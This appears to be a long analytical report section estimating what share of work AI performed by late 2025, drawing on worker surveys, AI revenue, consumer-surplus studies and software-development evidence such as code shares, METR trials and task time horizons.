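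The estimate for the euro area is higher. European Central Bank economists found that the median user saved three hours a week in 2026, or 7.7 percent of working time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). Just under half of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the economists put the total at about 3.8 percent of all hours. A few users reported very large savings, which have little effect on the median, so the average could be higher. But AI use in the survey rose from 41 percent of workers in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026, so the total for 2025 was probably lower.

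### From hours saved to the realised share

Hours saved is the closest survey measure of the realised share. The share of workers who use AI is much less informative, because someone who has AI correct one sentence counts as much as someone who has it write a whole report. The share of hours spent using AI measures time in which a person is still working. Only the question about the extra hours needed without AI measures work that people would otherwise have done themselves.

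The hours people save still differ from the hours of work AI does, because people spend some of the time they gain on checking. In the earlier contract example, the lawyer would report three hours saved, although AI did five hours of work. There is also an error in the other direction, because the question takes last week's work as given, including work nobody would have done without AI.

A simple calculation shows how far away the 20 percent threshold was. If 100 workers each have a workload that would take 40 hours without AI, AI has to save 800 of the 4,000 total hours to do 20 percent of the work. If 40 of the workers use AI, each user has to save 20 of their 40 hours, and would have to report in the survey that the week's work would have taken twice as long without AI. The published series would then show 25 percent rather than 20, because it divides the 800 hours saved by the 3,200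 hours people still worked.

Davidson's scale is more favourable to AI than this, because AI users tend to be better paid, physical work doesn't count, and AI gets credit even for work that people then check. The table makes these adjustments in turn, assuming that users earn 50 percent more per hour than other workers, that 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work (as in earlier sections), and that AI does five hours of work for every three hours saved (as in the contract example).

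| What counts towards the 20 percent | Share of their hours that users must save | Extra hours a user would report for a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| All hours, weighted equally | 50% | 40 |
| Hours weighted by pay | 40% | 27 |
| Cognitive work only, weighted by pay | 28% | 16 |
| The same, with credit for work that people check | 17% | 8 |
| *What users reported in November 2024* | *5%* | *2.2* |

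To reach 20 percent, users would have to save more than three times as much time as they reported, even on the most generous basis. Applying the same adjustments to the 2.0 percent for November 2025 gives 2.5 percent of all pay, 3.6 percent of cognitive pay, and about 6 percent with credit for work that people check. Fan and Nguyen's estimate implied similar shares for the same month, 3.8 percent of all pay and 5.4 percent of cognitive pay. Fan and Nguyen started from Claude's records and the economists started from workers' answers, so the agreement is some evidence that both estimates are roughly right.

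Office occupations provide another check, since almost all of their work is cognitive. In business and financial occupations, Bick and colleagues found savings of 1.5 percent of hours in early 2025 and 3.3 percent at the end of the year. That is fast growth, though figures for one occupational group rest on fewer answers and vary more between survey rounds. Workers in computing occupations had saved 2.5 percent of hours in November 2024.

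### What workers use AI for

Since August 2025, the survey has also covered individual tasks. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten O*NET activities that matter most in their occupation, and asked which ones they perform and which ones AI regularly helps with. Nearly 14,000 workers responded over four rounds up to May 2026. More than 80 percent of occupations and more than 40 percent of tasks had at least one in five workers using AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a majority of workers using it, and no task had more than 70 percent. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

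A rough average of the published distribution suggests that workers used AI for about 20 percent of their tasks. This figure includes any task that AI regularly helped with, even slightly, so it doesn't show that AI had automated 20 percent of tasks. AI saved about 2 percent of working hours over the same period, so it seems to have reduced the time needed for the tasks where people used it by only around a tenth.

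The study also tests how well exposure ratings predict use. Eloundou and colleagues' broad count, which includes tasks that need extra software, explains about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, while their narrow count explains less than 5 percent. An abstract that Bick and colleagues posted in July 2026 described the first result as half of the variation "across workers", but the August version shows that the same ratings explain only 8 percent of the differences between individual workers. The exact task someone performs explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and accounting for who the worker is raises this to 44 percent. Two accountants with the same duties may therefore use AI very differently, and age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference.

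Some of the largest gaps between exposure and use are in clerical jobs. Exposure ratings predicted that 54 percent of receptionists would use AI, but only 8 percent did. For medical secretaries, the prediction was 61 percent and the actual figure was 17 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, standardised procedures and weak incentives limit AI use in these jobs. Other gaps look more like noise. In the survey, 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, but the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate based on 20 people can easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

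The task data also show that chat records are a poor guide to which occupations are using AI most. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages are classified under "edit written materials or documents", but the occupations for which O*NET lists that task employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a research report, and a classifier that sees only the conversation can't tell what the text is for. The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of use in the records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only 22 percent in the survey.

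In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults how much they hand over to AI in ten common knowledge-work tasks (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Depending on the task, 25 to 57 percent of the people who do it used AI for it. But AI did most or all of the task for only 10 percent of those who design software or computer systems, and for less than 7 percent of those who do each of the other nine tasks.

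These answers allow another rough estimate. Suppose that on a typical task 5 percent of workers let AI do nine-tenths of the work, 30 percent let it do a quarter, and the rest do not use it. AI would then do 12 percent of the work on such tasks. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that people who use AI for a task do so every time. The estimate is also for knowledge work in mid-2026, when AI was better and more widely used than at the end of 2025.

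### Why fewer firms than workers use AI

Surveys of firms give much lower adoption rates than surveys of workers. About 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen 2026). In November 2025, about 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their job. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so the 18 percent figure is not comparable with earlier ones. Under the old method, the adoption rate had grown by 68 percent in the year to September.

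Both rates can be right because one counts firms and the other counts people. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with five workers each and ten with 500 each. If all the large firms and eight of the small ones adopt AI, 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92 percent of workers. If 44 percent of those workers use it, the rate among all workers is 41 percent.

Informal use probably widens the gap between worker and firm surveys. A worker can use a chatbot without the employer buying anything or knowing about it, so a manager surveyed about the firm's AI use may truthfully report none. The St. Louis Fed article cites a study in which only 5.4 percent of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, and concludes that most use by workers was still informal.

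Neither rate can be converted into a share of work, because a firm that uses AI to write one product description counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Firm surveys are more useful for judging whether companies had begun to reorganise their work, which is usually necessary before AI can take over a whole process.

### Errors in the answers

In these surveys, nobody times the work with and without AI, so the estimates of hours saved depend on workers' guesses, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The answer brackets in the Real-Time Population Survey also push its estimate up slightly, because the lowest is "less than one hour" and respondents can't say that AI made their work take longer. In the Census Bureau's survey, which allowed such answers, 10 percent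 of users said AI had saved no time and 3 percent said they had needed more time. Epoch AI's respondents said that about one in six of the tasks they did with AI now took longer, though some may have been doing more of the task or doing it better.

Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them should already account for time spent checking its work, if they remember to include it. Epoch AI found that workers used 66 percent of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6 percent unchanged. The time spent on small corrections is easy to forget when estimating a week's savings.

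Errors that make the total too low matter more here, because only correcting those could bring it closer to 20 percent. One source of such error is the top bracket, "four or more" hours. The average that the economists published for November 2024 is about what one gets by counting that bracket as four hours. If they do count it that way, the estimated savings for a user with a 40-hour week can't exceed 10 percent, and with 39 percent of workers using AI, the series can't exceed about 4 percent, even if AI had reached the 20 percent threshold.

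However, the answers make this unlikely. In November 2024, four-fifths of users reported saving less than four hours a week. If that was still true in late 2025, the other fifth would have to save more than 30 hours a week on average for the average across all users to reach eight hours, the figure in the most generous row of the table above.

In *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University survey, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 20,000 workers in the summer of 2026. Nine percent said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If its members saved 12 hours on average, the average across all workers was at most 2.2 hours, or 5.4 percent of a 40-hour week. With all the generous adjustments in the table, AI would then have done at most 14 percent of cognitive work. To reach 20 percent, the group would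 have to save at least 18 hours each. That is not impossible for mid-2026, but the survey used a non-random online sample, and heavy AI users may have been more likely to take part.

Surveys miss some AI use. Bick and colleagues describe their adoption rates as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions. Workers may also choose not to report time they have saved. In the Northeastern survey, 66 percent of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. If workers rest during the time they save, the economy gains no output, but the realised share is unaffected because AI has still done the work.

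The question about extra hours also leaves out work that AI takes over from someone else. In Epoch AI's survey, 20 percent of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analysing data, which 7.1 percent mentioned. Without AI, the colleague or contractor would have done the work, so the person who now gives it to AI would not have needed extra hours. Epoch AI did not ask how long these tasks used to take. If each of the 20 percent had previously given others four hours of work a week, the missing hours would come to 2 percent of all working time, about as much as the published total.

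Fully automated processes are even harder to detect. If AI took over all the invoice entry in the invented economy and firms dismissed 18 clerks, AI would be doing 10 percent of the work, measured by pay, and the remaining workers would truthfully report that it had saved them no time. Data entry shows signs of something similar. Its observed exposure in Claude's records was 67 percent, but only 27 percent of data entry workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used AI. Businesses may be sending this work directly to AI through their own software. If that happened on a large scale, employment statistics would show the effects more clearly than surveys of people who still have jobs.

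## AI revenue as a test of how much labour is automated

Surveys of employed people can miss work that AI has taken over completely. Sales figures can reflect that work, because a firm that has AI process its invoices without a worker usually has to pay for the AI. By the end of 2025, customers were spending roughly $100 billion a year on generative AI. Workers worldwide earn about 500 times as much, so AI could have been doing 20 percent of their work only if each dollar of revenue replaced about $100 of labour.

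### Turning task shares into dollars

Half of world GDP goes to workers, and Davidson's benchmark for 20 percent automation is a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year. On the same basis, his *Takeoff speeds report* values 1 percent at about $500 billion.

Many tasks are partly physical, which lowers the threshold from $10 trillion to $7 trillion if 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work, as in earlier sections. But Davidson adds that $10 trillion may be too low, because AI is cheaper to run than people and will probably produce more than they did. Suppose a firm used to pay translators for 1,000 pages a month and now has AI translate 5,000. The extra 4,000 pages have some value but replace nobody's work, so a test of how much labour AI has replaced should count only the first 1,000.

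### Revenue at the end of 2025

Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, their latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would end 2025 with a run rate of $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. An unsigned wiki page, *demand and revenue gap*, puts the final figure above $20 billion, citing OpenAI's finance chief. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

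A company's revenue for a whole year can be much lower than its year-end run rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, about half that rate. The run rate is the better figure here because the question is how much work AI was automating in December, not on average over the year.

These two companies are only part of the market, but adding up the revenue of every company counts some money several times. If a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool, its maker may pay Anthropic $15 for the model, and Anthropic may pay a cloud company $10 for computing. Together the three companies would report $45 in revenue, although the customer paid only $20.

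Published totals also cover very different things. In July 2025, the research company Gartner (2025) forecast that customers would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models that year. Two months later it forecast $1.478 trillion for all AI spending, a hundred times as much, but that total includes hardware such as servers. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compared several such totals, removed double counting from the revenue of 68 vendors, and arrived at a minimum of $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion for 2025.

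The newsletter Exponential View reached a similar figure. Its essay *next 24 months in ai* (2025) estimates that generative AI revenue grew by about 230 percent in 2025, to around $60 billion. If growth was steady, annualized revenue at the end of December was about 1.7 times the year's total, or roughly $100 billion. This fits the newsletter's later estimate, reported in DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, that customers paid $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $120 billion a year, excluding payments between AI companies.

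The table compares each count with Davidson's yardstick:

labour each dollar must replace = $10 trillion ÷ annual AI revenue.

| What the count covers | Revenue per year | Share of all labour income | Labour each dollar must replace to reach 20% | The same, if 70% of pay is for cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | $29 billion | 0.06% | $345 | $241 |
| All generative AI, whole of 2025 | $60 billion | 0.12% | $167 | $117 |
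| Dubach's floor, whole of 2025 | $63–73 billion | 0.13–0.15% | $138–158 | $97–111 |
| All generative AI, pace at the end of 2025 | About $100 billion | 0.2% | $100 | $70 |
| All generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | $120 billion | 0.24% | $83 | $58 |
| OpenAI (unnamed source) and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | 0.22% | $93 | $65 |

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had almost as much revenue as the whole sector had in the first quarter. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the quarter in its filing with the US financial regulator, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's $10 billion is less certain, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes it to one unnamed person.

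Estimates of OpenAI's run rate vary more and also rest on unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion in late September. But that pace would bring in $17.5 billion a quarter, and later reports give lower figures. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives $50 billion for the end of November. Using $50 billion instead of $40 billion for OpenAI would lower the last row of the table from $93 to $85.

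The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Counting the full price makes Anthropic look larger than OpenAI, but it suits this test better because the test concerns what customers pay.

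### Why revenue can understate automation

When several companies sell similar AI, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, however much labour the AI replaces. DeLong reports that $22.5 billion of the $30 billion customers paid in early 2026 went to data-centre operators, and the companies that make models and applications kept the remaining quarter.

That cost has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, reports that the cost of a given level of performance on tests in maths, science and games has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Suppose AI does a task for $1 that used to cost $10 in wages. If the price follows this trend, after a year AI will do the task for about 8 cents, and each dollar of revenue will replace about $130 of labour instead of $10. A task that AI has fully taken over could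 therefore come to add almost nothing to AI revenue.

The volume of AI work must have grown much faster than revenue, because the price of a given quality of AI fell. If customers in 2025 had paid one-thirteenth of the earlier price for the same quality and spent 3.3 times as much in total, they would have bought about 43 times as much AI. The average price falls more slowly than this because many customers move to newer and more expensive models.

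Some companies also sell AI for less than it costs them. OpenAI's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was -109 percent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. In 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, so it spent about $2.76 per dollar. Both totals include research and training as well as the cost of serving customers. If prices had covered all these costs and use had stayed the same, revenue would have been two or three times as high, which is a large correction but far short of a hundredfold.

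PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers were 8.5 percent of its weekly users in late 2026. The work ChatGPT does for the other 91.5 percent brings in no subscription revenue, though these users may use it less and for less valuable tasks.

Sales figures also exclude AI that firms run on their own computers, as AI companies do. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express, and Anthropic doesn't sell that work.

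Chip data give a rough idea of how much AI work could be missing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If the rest had produced as much value per chip as theirs did, the equivalent revenue would have been about $100 billion to $145 billion a year. That is close to the wider count in the table, so in-house systems would have to be far more productive than commercial ones to change the result.

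### What users would want in exchange for giving up AI

Consumer surplus is the value users get from AI beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who ran online choice experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026. They asked how much money users would accept to go without all generative AI tools for a month.

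| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use generative AI | 95 million | 115 million |
| Average compensation per month | $98 | $125 |
| Median compensation per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total per year | $112 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the number of users times the average amount they asked for to give up AI for a month, times twelve. Half of users in 2026 would have accepted $11.40 a month or less, so the total depends heavily on a minority who asked for large sums.

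The $172 billion estimate includes AI that people use for fun or for private errands, but it leaves out most of what employers gain, because a worker whose extra output goes to the firm has little reason to ask for compensation for losing the AI. It is still a useful indication of scale. Total US pay is about $10 trillion, so even if the full amount were replaced labour, it would be only 1.7 percent of pay.

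Stanford HAI argues that the surplus is far larger than US revenue from generative AI, and compares this with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators have captured only about 3 percent of the total benefit from major technologies. Dividing AI revenue by 3 percent would overstate the benefit, because the 3 percent covers only what innovators keep, and most AI revenue goes on to data-centre operators. Even this overestimate is about $3.3 trillion for the end of 2025. If all of it were replaced labour, AI would have been doing about 7 percent of all work, or 10 percent of cognitive work.

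### Why revenue can overstate automation

Some AI revenue doesn't come from replacing workers. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to iXBT. Other developers pay Anthropic for answers from Claude that they use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic's amended filing doesn't show how much revenue comes from distillation.

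Leisure use is common but probably makes up a smaller share of revenue than of conversations. iXBT reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, business customers now provide most of the company's revenue.

Trial spending may be more important. DeLong asks whether customers pay because AI is already useful to them, or because they want to have the engineering skills ready for later models. He thinks nobody knows. A firm that spends $1 million on an unsuccessful pilot adds as much to AI revenue as one that spends the same amount replacing its call centre.

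AI can also do work that no one did before, such as answering a dental practice's calls at night. However, most of the benefits that large US companies claim concern existing costs. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* reports that Exponential View coded what S&P 500 companies said on earnings calls about AI's impact from late 2022 to early 2026, and seven in ten claims were about cost rather than revenue. These are claims to investors rather than audited savings, and some cost savings have nothing to do with labour.

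### How much labour a dollar of AI replaces

The realised share depends on the average ratio between the value of the labour AI replaces and what customers pay for the AI. Self-reported time savings allow a rough estimate of this ratio for the United States. In November 2025, the hours people said AI saved them were worth about 2.5 percent of pay, or $250 billion a year. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, put US business spending on generative AI at $37 billion for 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. At that growth rate, annualised spending would have been around $60 billion by the end of the year.

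Each dollar spent on AI therefore saved about $4 to $7 of labour, depending on which spending figure is right. If work that people then check also counts, as on Davidson's scale, the range is about $7 to $11. The true ratio could be lower, because Menlo Ventures leaves out AI features in existing software and what firms pay to run models on cloud services, and workers also buy subscriptions themselves. It could be higher if the survey missed much work that firms had fully automated.

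Uber is one company where the value of AI's work can be compared with spending on AI. According to Business Engineer, Uber has committed to spending up to $1,500 per engineer per month on AI, or $18,000 a year, which puts it in the top tenth of 70,000 US businesses by AI spending per employee. Stanford HAI cites a 26 percent productivity gain from AI in software development. If an engineer costs Uber $300,000 a year (an assumption), that gain is worth $78,000, or about $4 for each dollar spent on AI at the cap. The ratio could be higher for engineers who spend less than the cap, and the 26 percent figure may be out of date for newer tools. But for the ratio to be 100 at the cap, AI would have to replace $1.8 million of labour per engineer each year, the equivalent of six more engineers.

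The ratio can be much higher on individual tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval test, trying GPT-5 first would have saved experts an average of 44 minutes per task, after accounting for time spent checking its work and redoing failed tasks. At $50 an hour, that saving is worth about $37. OpenAI measured the human times, but the AI costs used here are assumptions. GPT-5's ratio would be 18 if it cost $2 per task, and about 108 if it cost 34 cents, which Fan and Nguyen assumed for an average business conversation with Claude. GPT-5.2 would have saved about 173 minutes, worth $144, so its ratio would be 72 at $2 per task.

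A ratio of 100 is therefore possible for well-chosen tasks, but much less plausible as an average over all spending, which includes failed attempts, experiments, advertising and conversations that save only a few minutes. Fan and Nguyen's estimate of the labour AI saved in November 2025 implies an average of about 15, and they valued personal conversations as paid work.

Customers' behaviour suggests that many get more value from AI than they pay for. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Financial Express. That increase would be surprising if AI were barely worth its price, though some of it could come from firms extending their trials.

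### What revenue can rule out

The table applies different ratios to the pace of about $100 billion a year at the end of 2025.

| Labour replaced per dollar of revenue | Share of all pay | Share of cognitive pay |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1% | 1.4% |
| $10 | 2% | 2.9% |
| $30 | 6% | 8.6% |
| $70 | 14% | 20% |
| $100 | 20% | 29% |

If each dollar of AI revenue replaced $4 to $11 of labour, as the US data suggest, AI was doing about 1 to 3 percent of the world's cognitive work. This estimate doesn't independently confirm the survey results, because the ratios come partly from the survey. Given the revenue figures, a realised share of 20 percent would have required each dollar to replace at least six times as much labour as the highest ratio implies. Underpricing and free use might explain some of that gap, but to close it, AI would also have had to do a great deal of work almost for free without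 the people around it noticing.

Revenue does not set a similar upper limit on the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily perform. If AI could readily perform 40 percent of them but firms used it for only 2 percent, they would pay roughly the same as if it could perform only 2 percent. One of Davidson's rough extrapolations has this weakness. He supposed that the AI of 2022 could readily add $500 billion a year, or about 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and that each doubling of AI's value would take about ten times as much training computation. He based the growth rate on estimates of AI's market size, whose methods he said he didn't understand, and a market can grow because more firms adopt AI, not only because AI can do more.

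Revenue growth in 2026 also doesn't settle whether AI had reached 20 percent automation by 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $29 billion to $108 billion in about nine months. Firms may have been catching up with what the models of 2025 could already do, or paying for abilities that arrived with newer models. The sales figures are consistent with both explanations.

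## How far software development had been automated

Revenue figures combine all uses of AI, but for software, researchers can count output directly because programmers keep digital records of every change to their code. Programming also suits AI unusually well because instructions and results are both text, and automated tests can catch many mistakes before anyone looks at the code. Computing made up more than a third of the chats in Claude's records, far more than its share of jobs. If AI had automated 20 percent of any large occupation by the end of 2025, that occupation was most likely software development.

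### The share of code that AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. Google put the figure at about 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80 percent in May 2026.

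Anthropic and Google count different things. Anthropic counts lines it merged into its main codebase and can attribute to Claude. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Google counts code that AI generated and engineers approved, which could include suggestions that complete a line the programmer had started.

Both companies sell AI, so they are probably ahead of most employers in using it. To get a wider, independent estimate, Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code). Most of the human-written examples dated from 2018, before capable models existed. To make AI versions, the researchers had one language model describe each function in English and another write new code from the description. They then ran the classifier on open-source Python projects.

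By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of US developers' Python functions, compared with 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France and 20 percent in India. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti 2025), a preprint of the same work, had put the US figure at 30.1 percent. These estimates predate Claude Code and similar agents, so the share was probably higher a year later, though it is hard to say by how much. In February 2026, METR (2026) cited a figure of about 4 percent for Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but this covers only one tool.

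### From code to working time

Programmers also decide what to build, review each other's changes, test the result and go to meetings, so an AI that writes 80 percent of a company's code does not do 80 percent of its programmers' work. In an analysis of Anthropic's figures, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that AI researchers spent half their time coding before AI. That was roughly the median answer from people he asked, and he is very unsure of it.

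Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and used to spend 20 of them writing code. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, which would have taken the developer 16 hours if every line takes equally long to write. Explaining the tasks to AI and checking the results takes six hours. On Davidson's scale, AI does 16 of the 40 hours of work, or 40 percent of the job, but the developer saves only ten hours, or 25 percent. The table shows the results for other shares of code, assuming the same six hours of explaining and checking for every 16 hours of coding that AI replaces, and for a developer who spends only 30 percent of the week coding.

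| Share of code AI writes | Share of the job, if half is coding | Time saved, if half is coding | Share of the job, if 30% is coding | Time saved, if 30% is coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (US Python functions, end of 2024) | 15% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% (Google, autumn 2025) | 25% | 16% | 15% | 9% |
| 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | 40% | 25% | 24% | 15% |

The real figures would be lower if AI mostly writes lines of code people could have typed quickly, and higher if it also helps with testing and review.

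Measured output gives a similar result for 2024. Daniotti and co-authors compared each developer's output over time and found that developers made 3.6 percent more commits when AI wrote 29 percent of their code. Experienced developers gained 6.2 percent, while beginners, who used AI more, had no significant gain. Errors in detecting AI code probably make these estimates too low. The researchers also averaged the gains from earlier experiments and calculated that having AI write 29 percent of code would raise productivity by 6.0 to 15.7 percent.

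### METR's trials

AI can also write code without saving any time. In a randomised trial, METR tested 16 developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

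In one trial, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The slowdown may not hold for software development in general, because these developers already knew their large codebases well and so had less to gain from AI than most.

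METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the new ones 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. The interval for returning developers runs from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, and the interval for new developers from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

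The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. METR also found it hard to time developers who worked on something else while an agent ran. It considers the result a likely lower bound and very weak evidence of the gain's size. METR (2026) still concludes in a progress report that recent models speed developers up.

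### More code, fewer finished products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for longer, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is added. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools.

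The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90 percent of them. Not all of the increase was due to AI. In the preferred estimate of He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month, AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent increase was not statistically significant. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use.

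At 1.46 times the output, the same pull requests would have taken 46 percent more hours without AI. AI therefore saved about 32 percent of the work (0.46 ÷ 1.46), although it wrote 90 percent of the pull requests. That figure covers only work that ends in a pull request, so it excludes design, meetings and mentoring.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

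This is close to a practical version of Davidson's one-year test, since management had made the change a priority. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones, so the answer depends heavily on the type of code. The company was unusually well placed to benefit, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Some of the gain may also date from 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five months after the target was set and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with them.

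Finished software has increased much less than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub users from 2022 to 2026. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people one year earlier, when fewer developers used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

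| Output per developer | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A parameter called the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), output at one stage is

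output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same then raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to review it and prepare it for users.

The number of releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also found little sign of extra value in four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Their data don't cover software that companies build for themselves, where AI may have helped more.

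### How long a task AI could complete

Output depends on how people use AI, but METR also measures what AI can do on its own. It measures or estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of software and research tasks, then has AI models attempt them. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

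The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same month, had a much shorter 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes.

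In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks. This raised the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on the new test. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It later corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

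Converting time horizons into a capability share requires knowing how developers' hours divide among tasks of different lengths, and how closely those tasks resemble METR's. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI could do five hours of an eight-hour day. Davidson's rule of splitting work into its smallest parts raises AI's share, because many parts of programming, such as writing a function or fixing a failed test, take less than half an hour. If all coding consisted of such parts and AI could do 80 percent of them, it could do 40 percent of a job that is half coding, or 24 percent of one that is 30 percent coding.

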